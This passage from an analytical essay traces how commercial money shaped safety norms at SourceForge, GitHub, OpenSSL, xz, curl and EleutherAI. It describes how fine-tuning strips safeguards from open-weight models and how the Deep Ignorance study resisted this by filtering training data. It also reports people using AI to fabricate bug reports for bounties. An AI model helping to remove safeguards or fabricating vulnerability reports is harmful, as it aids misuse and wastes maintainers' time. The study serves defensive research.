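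### Decline, sale and reversal

Many projects left SourceForge after 2013 and gave DevShare as a main reason, but the site was already declining. Tamburri and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2011, when GitHub overtook SourceForge in commits, the changes that programmers record. After DevShare, SourceForge abruptly lost people and projects, and it kept losing them.

In interviews, four SourceForge team members described several other problems. The site had three main developers and a part-time manager, who were busy rewriting its ageing code and dismissed the new collaborative tools as a fad. One interviewee said the owners changed about every 18 months. DevShare was the company's decision, not the team's, and some developers left over it.

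Four people are a small sample for a history, although they made up a large part of the core team. The paper also states that GameStop acquired SourceForge around 2015, but Dice still owned it then. Its order of events is still plausible. The site was losing developers and advertising income before it started bundling, and bundling then drove more developers away. SourceForge broke the norm because of commercial pressure, but much of that pressure came from competition with a better product.

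SourceForge reported less alarming figures, with more than 450,000 registered projects in 2015 and over 1.5 billion downloads in the year to January. But registrations include projects that nobody maintains, and people can keep downloading files long after the developers have left.

In January 2016, DHI Group (formerly Dice) sold SourceForge and Slashdot to BIZX, which ended DevShare within weeks. In *SourceForge Acquisition and Future Plans*, BIZX's president, Abbott, promised never to revive DevShare and wrote that the company was "more interested in doing the right thing than making extra short-term profit". gHacks checked FileZilla's download and reported in *Good News, Sourceforge stops bundling adware with installers* that the extra installer was gone.

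BIZX, a commercial buyer, thus restored a safety practice that an earlier commercial owner had weakened. It had its own reasons to do so, since a download site that browsers and ad blockers treat as dangerous is worth little. SourceForge also went back to mirroring projects hosted elsewhere. It keeps a directory of these mirrors and refers anyone with concerns to its support team, but this does not give projects the permanent right to leave that GIMP had requested.

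### GitHub's exploit policy

GitHub opened in 2008, and Microsoft bought it in 2018. A year later GitHub (2019) introduced Sponsors, which let people pay open-source developers directly, and offered to match up to $5,000 of contributions in a developer's first year. Like DevShare, Sponsors gave volunteers an income, but the money came from people who chose to support them.

The most serious early dispute over safety concerned exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration code for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Hacking groups were already using the flaws widely, but Microsoft had released a fix, and security researchers normally publish such code once a fix exists. According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), defenders can test their systems with the code,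 and researchers build their reputations on it.

Critics suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner's product, but there was also a real safety argument for the removal, because many servers were under attack. GitHub continued to host Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit that includes the EternalBlue exploits for Windows. So Microsoft had clearly not banned all code that attacked its products, though it may still have influenced this decision.

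On April 29 GitHub published a draft policy and gave the public until June 1 to comment. The draft would have let it remove malware "in support of ongoing and active attacks". A broad reading of that wording could have covered almost any exploit that criminals were using, including code that defenders needed. SecurityWeek reported that security researchers were unhappy with the draft.

The final version, published on June 4, explicitly permits research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling infected computers. The Hacker News (2021) noted that GitHub may still act to disrupt ongoing attacks. Gorwa and Veale read the final policy as narrower than the draft and concerned mainly with attacks that use GitHub's servers to distribute malware. On that reading, the Exchange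 code could probably have stayed up unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub.

GitHub consulted the researchers only after it had removed the code, but it revised its draft rule in response to their objections. The final rule formalized the researchers' norm and gave them more protection than the draft had.

A well-funded host can also defend its users. In 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos. GitHub took it down, then restored it after legal advice and a public outcry. It also committed $1 million, a sum few volunteer hosts could afford, to a new fund to help developers contest similar demands.

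### GitHub and deepfake software

GitHub's handling of deepfake software was less consistent. The best-known project, faceswap, puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Its developers wrote in the project's introductory file that it was not for "inappropriate content", but some of them contributed through anonymous accounts. Gorwa and Veale see the anonymity as a sign that the developers knew how others would use the software, because work on such a popular project would normally earn a programmer status.

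In 2018 GitHub appears to have restricted faceswap to logged-in users. This was mild gating, since anyone could open an account, and it was gone by sometime in 2019. Gorwa and Veale do not connect either change to Microsoft's purchase of GitHub.

DeepNude, which appeared in 2019, had the much narrower purpose of generating naked versions of photographs of clothed women. After an outcry, its creator withdrew it from GitHub, but other people reconstructed the model and uploaded copies. GitHub removed these after users reported them, citing its ban on sexually obscene content.

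GitHub had written that rule with pictures and text in mind, and it barely covered software that could generate them. By August 2023 GitHub had reworded it to cover content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse", which is broad enough to include models. Gorwa and Veale still found several apparent DeepNude copies on the site that autumn, four years after the first removals.

### How the two owners compare

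SourceForge's revenue model directly rewarded harming users, because the company earned money by showing unwanted software to people who had come for something else, and confusing pages brought in more clicks. GitHub charged developers for private storage of their code, so adding advertising software to downloads would have angered its customers. This difference explains the bundling well but explains much less about deepfakes, because searching for copies of DeepNude costs GitHub money and the women in the pictures are mostly not its customers.

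Leaving was technically easy for developers because Git, the version-control software on which GitHub is built, gives every contributor a full copy of a project's history. Links, bug reports and contacts are harder to move. *Before GitHub* (2026), by a programmer who had moved from SourceForge to self-hosting, then Bitbucket and finally GitHub, describes GitHub as the place where many professional relationships began.

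GIMP's experience also shows how an owner can profit from a project's departure. Once the team had moved, SourceForge could call the old page abandoned and take it over. Users who kept arriving through old links then received the advertising software. DevShare lasted 27 months after GIMP left, but SourceForge stopped the offers on GIMP's page within days of the story reaching the press.

This only partly fits Doctorow's argument. SourceForge worsened its service while developers were already leaving, when he would expect competition to restrain it. An owner that expects a site to keep shrinking may value quick income more than a good reputation. The threat of developers leaving probably restrains an owner most when its business is growing.

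The two companies also made rules differently. After the 2015 scandal, SourceForge promised a forum and a panel of community advisers, whereas GitHub published its exploit policy as a draft and revised it in response to criticism. Many security researchers use GitHub and know how to comment on a draft there. But people whose faces appear in deepfakes may not know that the software exists, so a public consultation among GitHub's users could easily miss them.

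Two cases cannot establish that advertising corrupts a code host or that a wealthy owner protects it. SourceForge was shrinking while GitHub was growing, and that alone could explain much of the difference between them. Neither began as a volunteer organisation, so neither has an earlier period without commercial pressure to use as a comparison. No one counted how many people installed unwanted software from SourceForge, or how many exploits and deepfake tools GitHub removed before and after its sale.

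Non-commercial hosts have problems of their own. TuxFamily, a volunteer-run service for free software, once spread its downloads over four servers, which failed one after another. LWN reported that the last was more than 600 kilometres from anyone who could repair it.

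## OpenSSL: security before and after companies paid for it

A file can contain a dangerous flaw even when a code host delivers it exactly as its developers wrote it. Preventing such flaws depends on the people who write and review the code. In 2014, much of the internet's encryption relied on the few developers of OpenSSL, a free software library first released in 1998. Websites used it for TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a server, and companies built it into firewalls, phones and banking systems.

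### A small team with more customers than time

OpenSSL already earned some money from companies. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, described the arrangement in an April 2014 essay that Zeus News reproduced. The project's foundation sold its developers' time at $250 an hour and had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Nearly all the contracts paid for something specific, such as a new feature or a US government certification, rather than for code review or general upkeep. Marquess thought the certification work arguably made the code worse.

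Unrestricted donations to OpenSSL came to about $2,000 a year. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a library of more than half a million lines of code. According to Portside, Marquess said that OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

The most detailed study of OpenSSL is Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Walden writes that the project had no full-time developers in early 2014, whereas Marquess counted one, Stephen Henson, who had no other job and lived on contract work. The project had almost 1,500 unresolved issues, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and no release plan, and it still supported a version from 2005.

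### Heartbleed

The flaw that made OpenSSL famous was in a minor feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity. The fix discards any message whose stated length is greater than its real one.

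OpenSSL shipped the faulty feature in March 2012. Neel Mehta, a Google security employee, found the flaw two years later, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently within days. OpenSSL released the fix on April 7, 2014.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites had installed the fix before the first scan. The upper figure includes all sites that still had the heartbeat feature and ran server software known to be affected. The lower figure includes only those that also supported other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL. At least 44 of the 100 most visited websites were vulnerable.

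All of those 100 sites installed the repair within 48 hours, but 3% of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. The repair also didn't protect a site if someone had already copied its key. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. In traffic recorded at four locations, the researchers found no attacks from before the announcement, and the first attempts came less than a day after it.

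Marquess's own account makes it harder to blame the flaw on lack of money. A co-author of the heartbeat standard wrote the code, the OpenSSL team reviewed it, and large companies and governments used it for two years without noticing the flaw. Marquess also wrote that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often", given how few people maintained the library.

### What the companies paid for

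In the week after the announcement, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000. Much more money came from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund the Linux Foundation set up with contributions from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The fund paid for a security audit and for two full-time developers for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them paid to work full-time.

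The fund also supported the team's first in-person meeting in late 2014, where members drafted a release strategy, a style guide and a security policy. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every code change, and from 2017 two people had to. The project also published a policy for handling vulnerability reports. In this case commercial money led volunteers to write down safety norms that had been informal or missing.

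The 2016 audit reported four potentially serious flaws and several minor ones, but only one of OpenSSL's published vulnerabilities is credited to the auditors. Automated testing appears to have found more. Walden found 16 vulnerability reports that named the technique used to find the flaw, and in all 16 it was fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Nine of the 16 came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects.

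### Walden's before-and-after study

To measure the change, Walden used a method called regression discontinuity. He fitted a straight line to each monthly measure before a cut-off date and another line after it, and then tested whether the level or the slope had changed. In symbols,

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

where y is the measure in month t, c is the cut-off month, and D is 0 before the cut-off and 1 from then on. The size of the sudden jump is τ, the change in slope is β₂, and ε is the variation that the lines do not explain. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued if nothing had happened.

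Walden set the cut-off for activity at April 2014, the month of Heartbleed, and the cut-off for the code at February 2015, when the team began a major clean-up. The first five rows below are the fitted levels on either side of the relevant cut-off, and the last three are counts or averages for versions and periods.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
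| Contributors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Statements in the code | 113,300 | 101,100 |
| Deepest nesting of instructions | 13 levels | 7 levels |
| Index of inconsistent style | 57 | 4 |
| Automated tests of single functions | 42 | 152 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, 7 in 2017–2019 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–2016, 4.2 in 2017–2019 |

Walden sees the rise in reported vulnerabilities as good news because people were finally looking for them. Only five of the 91 reported between 2014 and 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the team was mostly fixing old mistakes. People had also had less time to find flaws in the newer code. The later figure of seven a year matches the average for the four years before Heartbleed, but those earlier flaws were more severe.

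Some of the other improvements mean less than their size suggests. The style index and the nesting depth fell when the team reformatted the whole library, which makes code easier to read but does not by itself remove flaws. Walden chose the February 2015 cut-off by looking for a jump in the data, so he was bound to find one there, but the clean-up did begin that month according to the project's own records.

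The study cannot fully separate the effects of the money from those of the scandal. Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, and 331 of the 554 people who contributed afterwards did so only once. Walden had no comparison project and could interview only one developer. Still, two details suggest that paid time made a difference. The code changed little at the height of the publicity, and the large changes came ten months later, after the project had built its team and planned the work. Developers also stopped mentioning fixes prompted by Coverity, an automated code scanner, in January 2009 and resumed in May 2014, so finding people to act on the scanner's results had probably been harder than getting the scanner.

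Most of the gains lasted at least until the end of 2019, when the data end. By then the original three-year grants were over. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year to pay salaries, so since 2020 OpenSSL has relied mainly on support contracts. In 2023 it had just over 70, which paid for eight full-time staff. Many customers wanted help with obsolete versions or a certificate for their own products, much as they had before Heartbleed. But the contracts now bring in enough to pay a permanent team, which can also do work that no customer requests.

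### xz and the unpaid maintainer

An attack discovered in 2024 showed how someone could exploit a volunteer's exhaustion. xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, had one long-standing maintainer, Lasse Collin. From 2021 an account using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases.

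In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on a server through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on March 29. It had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

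A salary might have made Collin less vulnerable to the pressure, and a second paid maintainer would have left Jia Tan with less to offer. But a company that decided to fund xz in 2023 might well have hired Jia Tan, by then the project's most active contributor. Stricter review would have helped only partly, because some of the malicious code was in the release packages and not in the public repository that reviewers normally read.

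Freund's discovery, too, only partly supports the case for corporate money. Microsoft employed him to work on a database, and nobody had asked him to check xz. But the company gave a skilled engineer enough time to investigate something odd, as Google had with Mehta. Both discoveries depended on someone at a large company happening to look.

### Does paying maintainers improve security?

The best-known survey on this question comes from Tidelift, a company that sold subscriptions to businesses and used part of the income to pay maintainers. Its *2024 State of the Open Source Maintainer Report* surveyed more than 400 maintainers, 60% of whom were unpaid. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow a set of important security and maintenance practices.

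Tidelift had an obvious interest in that result. It also paid maintainers on the condition that they follow such practices, so the survey may partly reflect its own contracts. And companies tend to pay for projects that are already popular and well run. The answers are consistent with a real benefit from pay, but they don't establish its size.

An earlier survey gives reason to doubt that general funding will reach security work. The *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey*, by the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard, covered nearly 1,200 contributors to free and open-source software, about half of whose employers paid for some of their contributions. On average, they spent a little over 2% of their contributing time on security and showed little interest in spending more. The Linux Foundation also had a stake in the subject because it raises money for open-source security, but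 it had little to gain from finding that contributors dislike the work. If the answers are accurate, a funder who wants more security review has to pay for it specifically, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did.

### curl and the cost of paying for reports

The form of payment also matters. curl is a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a few colleagues sell support for it. Until January 2026, the project also ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN.

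Once people could generate a convincing report with AI in minutes, many reported flaws that did not exist. Stenberg believed they did it for the money, which he thought explained why "every report is labeled critical". He tried a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the false reports without ending them. The project then dropped the rewards, saying a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

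The rewards attracted new people with bad motives. This mechanism differs from crowding out, in which rewards weaken the good motives people already have. A reporter risked only a few minutes for a chance at thousands of dollars, while the maintainers had to investigate every claim.

By April the false reports had almost disappeared. In his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that about 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. Reports were also arriving about twice as often as in 2025, even though nobody was paying for them. Ending the bounty is probably not the main reason the reports improved. In a poll that Stenberg called unscientific, developers of more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told him they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that the AI tools had improved.

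The bad reports to curl gave way to an even larger number of good ones. The maintainers stopped handling vulnerability reports for July 2026 but continued to help paying customers. Stenberg noted on daniel.haxx.se that no additional company bought a support contract, and concluded that commercial users were not worried. Those users may also have assumed that the volunteers would resume handling reports in August.

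By October curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have released a repair, but the workload led curl to start handling flaws of low and medium severity in public on October 26. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but he hopes that more people will help with the repairs. Money was at most an indirect cause of the change.

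Companies have put more resources into finding flaws than into repairing them. Anthropic scans important open-source projects with AI for free, and in September its scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in years. In November it reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Some reports came with a usable repair, but most needed human work, and eleven bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

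The support contracts have worked better than the bounty did. Stenberg (2026) explained in *ignore the slop* that customers pay for secure releases, so the maintainers who serve them have a contractual duty to fix real flaws. He also cited the project's reputation and its duty to users, so it might well fix them without the contracts. Paying customers get one safety advantage over most other users, because curl warned them about September's serious flaw before it published the details.

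### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes companies legally responsible for the security of the hardware and software they sell in the EU, including any free components. These companies will have to design their products securely, document them, assess whether they comply with the Act and handle vulnerabilities.

Most of this applies only from December 11, 2027. The main duty already in force is reporting, which began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has affected the product, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations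 take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market.

Free software falls under these rules only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Under the Act (text on EUR-Lex), that can include charging more than cost for technical support, or accepting donations that exceed a project's costs with the aim of making a profit. Money or code from a manufacturer does not by itself make a project commercial, nor does development by a non-profit that spends all its surplus on non-profit aims. People who only contribute code to someone else's project are exempt.

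The Act also creates a category, open-source software stewards, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents, but they face no administrative fines for breaking these rules, according to the European Commission.

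Stewards probably do not have to do any of this yet. Article 71, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), sets earlier start dates for manufacturers' reporting duties and some rules for national authorities, but not for the article on stewards. Read literally, this means that all the stewards' duties start in December 2027. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a guide from a compliance vendor, dates their reporting duty from September 2026, because that duty refers back to the article on manufacturers' reporting. A cautious foundation would already report. By December 11, 2026, EU countries should have approved enough bodies to carry out product assessments.

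The Act does not oblige companies to pay the maintainers of the free software they use. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component will have to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. That could spare projects like curl some work, or it could bring them many more reports and questions from companies that need evidence for their compliance files. The Act also allows for voluntary security attestations of free software, which manufacturers could finance. Whether they do will depend on whether this costs them less than checking the software themselves.

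## EleutherAI: release decisions in a volunteer language-model group

The maintainers of OpenSSL or curl can repair a flaw and publish a new version, but developers of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The main safety norm for model developers is therefore to weigh the likely harm before they publish, and to delay or withhold the model if that harm looks too great. Researchers argued publicly over this norm in 2019, a year before one of them helped found EleutherAI.

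### GPT-2 and the student who changed his mind

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. It called the decision an experiment and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that withholding it would give the field time to discuss the risks.

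In May OpenAI turned the delay into a procedure called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this as publishing progressively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study risks and benefits. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Meanwhile, outside partners tested the larger versions of GPT-2. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

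Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its results harder to check, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, decided to publish his own copy of GPT-2. The work, which he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, took him about 200 hours and €600–800, plus a large amount of free computing time from Google. He announced that he would release the model on July 1, 2019, unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

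OpenAI staff spoke with Leahy for an hour but did not persuade him to keep his copy of GPT-2 private. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, convinced him to do so. Leahy still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he came to believe that somebody would eventually build a model that was, and that researchers would by then need a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

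In an *Addendum* to his explanation, Leahy reported that the copy performed poorly, scoring 109 on one standard measure of prediction error, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He thought it was probably less dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. Withholding it protected almost nobody directly, and he did it mainly to support the norm.

A norm of this kind is fragile because a single dissenter can defeat it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If five groups decide independently and each has a one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Several organisations, including Hugging Face, followed OpenAI's approach or held back their largest models. But two master's students at Brown University published their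 replication, *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the original. They argued that many others could do the same work, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

### A Discord server with donated computers

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and offered access to it only through a commercial service. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started the Discord server that became EleutherAI, for people who wanted to build an open equivalent. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership, and anyone could read nearly all its discussions.

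EleutherAI's first computing power came from the Google programme that Leahy had used for GPT-2. In January 2021 the group announced a second supplier, the cloud company CoreWeave. According to EleutherAI, no money changed hands. CoreWeave would provide the processors for a model on the scale of GPT-3, and the volunteers would thank it publicly, try to make a version cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

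The volunteers had already planned to publish the model, but promising CoreWeave the weights before anyone had trained or tested it left them less room to weigh its potential harm once it was finished. CoreWeave also benefited directly. When the group announced the finished model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022, people could use it immediately through a new service run by CoreWeave and the software company Anlatan. The group released the weights to the public a week later.

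EleutherAI released two GPT-Neo models in March 2021, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then GPT-J in June 2021, with 6 billion, and later GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion. Each release included the largest GPT-3-style model that the public could download at the time. Somebody later trained GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan to make the notorious GPT-4chan. The volunteers had finished the GPT-Neo models months before releasing them. They regarded the models as practice runs and, by their own account, forgot about them rather than holding them back out of caution.

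### The case for releasing, and its critics

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three main arguments. The first is that some safety research requires access to the model itself. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's service cannot examine the parameters to find out how the model produces its answers. Some abilities also appear only in large models. Since GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, the group was confident that models of that size could not cause one. It considered this a good time to study them, before more dangerous ones arrived.

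The second argument is that withholding a model would achieve little. The GPT-3 paper had shown that anyone with enough money could build such a model by scaling up a known design, and EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage was done when the paper appeared. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and expected them to obtain the technology anyway. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing machine-written text would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not", and that the group's main influence would be to give academics access.

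Finally, EleutherAI argued that language models exploit weaknesses in how society handles information, and that these weaknesses would remain if the models stayed secret. It compared the models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned for making pictures easier to fake.

The first argument has held up best, because researchers did use the models. The second depends on the guess about bad actors, for which the post offers no data. Well-funded groups could train their own models, but a free download mostly helps people who cannot, including spammers and harassers. If they cause more than a small share of the harm, publishing the weights matters more than EleutherAI allowed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had already questioned the Photoshop comparison during the GPT-2 dispute. A forger edits pictures one at a time, whereas a language model can write thousands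 of different messages with almost no extra effort.

Critics who thought the releases reckless also objected that public models and training code might help people build more powerful systems sooner, before anyone knew how to control them. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper published with the model, acknowledged this risk and argued that the benefits outweighed it. The volunteers made this judgment about their own project, and nobody outside it had a vote.

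Leahy's reasoning from 2019 is awkward for EleutherAI too. He had withheld a nearly harmless model because he wanted researchers to defer to each other's safety concerns while the stakes were low. A year later he helped start a project to reproduce a model whose developer had kept its weights private. One could reply that EleutherAI debated the risks at length, as the norm requires, and reached a different answer. But if every group makes its own decision, the norm does not stop the most optimistic group from releasing a model that the others would withhold.

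Other critics objected to withholding models. EleutherAI described the alarm about language models as close to "security theatre", since a company could give up little by restricting its model to a paid service and then present this as a contribution to safety. Elsewhere it said that companies have incentives to play down risks and discourage outsiders from looking for flaws. Restricting GPT-3 to a paid service was both cautious and a source of income, so OpenAI's conduct does not show which mattered more. GPT-2 is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because OpenAI published the full model within nine months.

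The early fears about GPT-2 now look premature. Jack Clark, who had helped announce it, later compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

EleutherAI said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so this limit has never required the group to withhold a model.

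### Secrets in a public chat room

Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI seriously considered the risks of its major releases but could not examine every conversation during development in the same way. It relied on "community norms" to keep people from sharing dangerous information.

Leahy later said that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, and that it had delayed or withheld some findings. He thought the volunteers had handled these findings remarkably well, though he said that being an open community made this difficult. Outsiders cannot check how often the group held findings back, because unpublished findings leave no public record. His account shows that the norm covered ideas as well as models, and that it depended on the discretion of whoever was in the conversation.

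### Three organisations with paid staff

After GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI nearly collapsed. EleutherAI admits in its history of the period that it was training volunteers in skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. Leo Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, joined OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who knew how to build image generators. As active members left, others had less reason to stay.

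Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company that launched in March 2022. Leahy had concluded that unpaid people rarely do boring work. EleutherAI joked in its history that he wanted an organisation where he could legally make employees hang up pictures of geese "(and to not share infohazards!)". An infohazard is information that could cause harm if it spread.

The joke described a real policy, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covers discoveries that could help others build artificial general intelligence sooner. Safety researchers may make such discoveries by accident. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with named individuals and a private one only with certain groups. If someone asks, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* also tells them to admit that they are following a secrecy policy and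 explain why.

Conjecture also decided not to publish models by default, though it allowed exceptions. This turned an informal norm into much stricter workplace rules. Conjecture gave safety as the reason, but the same rules would also protect trade secrets, and an outsider could not easily tell which purpose they served. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk.

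CarperAI, which Louis Castricato started as a laboratory within EleutherAI, took the opposite approach. It worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to which of its answers people prefer. Companies use this method to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. CarperAI wanted every laboratory to be able to use the method, and published two software libraries, trlX and OpenELM. Within about eight months it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Its main product could help people make models safer, but users chose which answers to reward.

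EleutherAI announced in early 2023 that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, funded by donations and grants. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, had spent the previous summer planning the change, and Stability AI had supported the group during the recovery. EleutherAI explained that most people could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. The group promised to keep its server open and its research public. Leahy gave up his leadership role but joined the board.

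Hiring paid staff affected the three organisations differently. Conjecture used employment to enforce secrecy, while CarperAI and EleutherAI used it to produce more public work. The founders' beliefs about which information was dangerous explain this difference better than the presence of money does.

### Deep Ignorance: removing knowledge before release

EleutherAI's most substantial later work on release safety focuses on what a model learns during its main training. Developers usually add safeguards after that stage. Anyone who has the weights can then remove the safeguards with a little further training, often within a few hundred steps, because the model retains the underlying knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford examined whether a model would resist such tampering if the dangerous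 material had been left out of its training data.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on all the data. For the others, they first removed text related to biological weapons. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 specialist biology documents, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The strictest version removed every match, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a second model in the final stage to keep harmless documents that had matched by accident. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

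The researchers tested the filtered models with biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original four-choice questions just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. In a harder format that did not show the answer choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

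The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the kind of material the filter had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards had withstood. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

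The attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and the researchers concede that a determined attacker could continue for longer. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, since their dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to create. Filtering also failed when the attacker put the relevant information in the question. Circuit breaking helped with that, but every defence they tried failed when the attacker combined further training with supplied information.

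Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour, because a model needs particular facts to help with a weapon but can learn to be abusive from almost anything. When other groups filtered out toxic text in earlier studies, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The experiment also used fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how well filtering would work on a leading model in 2026.

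O'Brien and colleagues published the models, including the unfiltered one, because stronger open models were already available. EleutherAI had defended its releases in 2021 on similar grounds. This time, however, the researchers withheld the text they had filtered out, and said they did so "in an abundance of caution".

### Did non-profit funding preserve the norm?

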